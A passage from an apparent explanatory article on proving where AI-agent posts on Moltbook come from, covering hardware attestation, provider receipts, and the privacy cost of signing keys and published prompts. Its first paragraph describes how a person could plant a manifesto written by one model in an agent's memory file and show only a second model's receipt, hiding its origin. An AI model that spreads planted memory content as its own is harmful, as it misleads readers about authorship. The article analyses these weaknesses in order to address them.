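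For models that run on an operator's own machine, the equivalent is attestation, in which a secure chip signs a statement identifying the software that ran. This can show that a particular model produced the text but, like the provider's receipt, it can't show who wrote the files and forum posts in the prompt. A person could also have one model write the manifesto, save it in the agent's memory file, and present only the receipt from a second model that read it. The revealed prompt would then contain the manifesto without showing where it came from.

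### The cost in privacy

Signing every post with the same key lets others link everything an agent does, on Moltbook and on any other site that accepts the key. StrongDM encourages operators to connect their agents to web domains and GitHub accounts, which builds trust but can reveal who the operator is. An operator who uses a pseudonym would lose much of the protection it provides.

Revealing the prompt behind a post could expose private information. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that many Moltbook accounts belonged to personal assistants that read their owners' email and managed their calendars. Some of the models that Wilson and colleagues used could take in roughly 150,000 words, so the full prompt behind a 200-word post could include months of private messages, some from people who never agreed to have an agent read them. Moltbook has leaked email addresses and private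 messages, which is a good reason not to store prompts there.

An operator could black out private passages before publishing a prompt, but could also black out a request for the manifesto. An independent reviewer could read the whole prompt in confidence and publish only the parts that bear on the post. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, though that is easier than trusting an anonymous operator.
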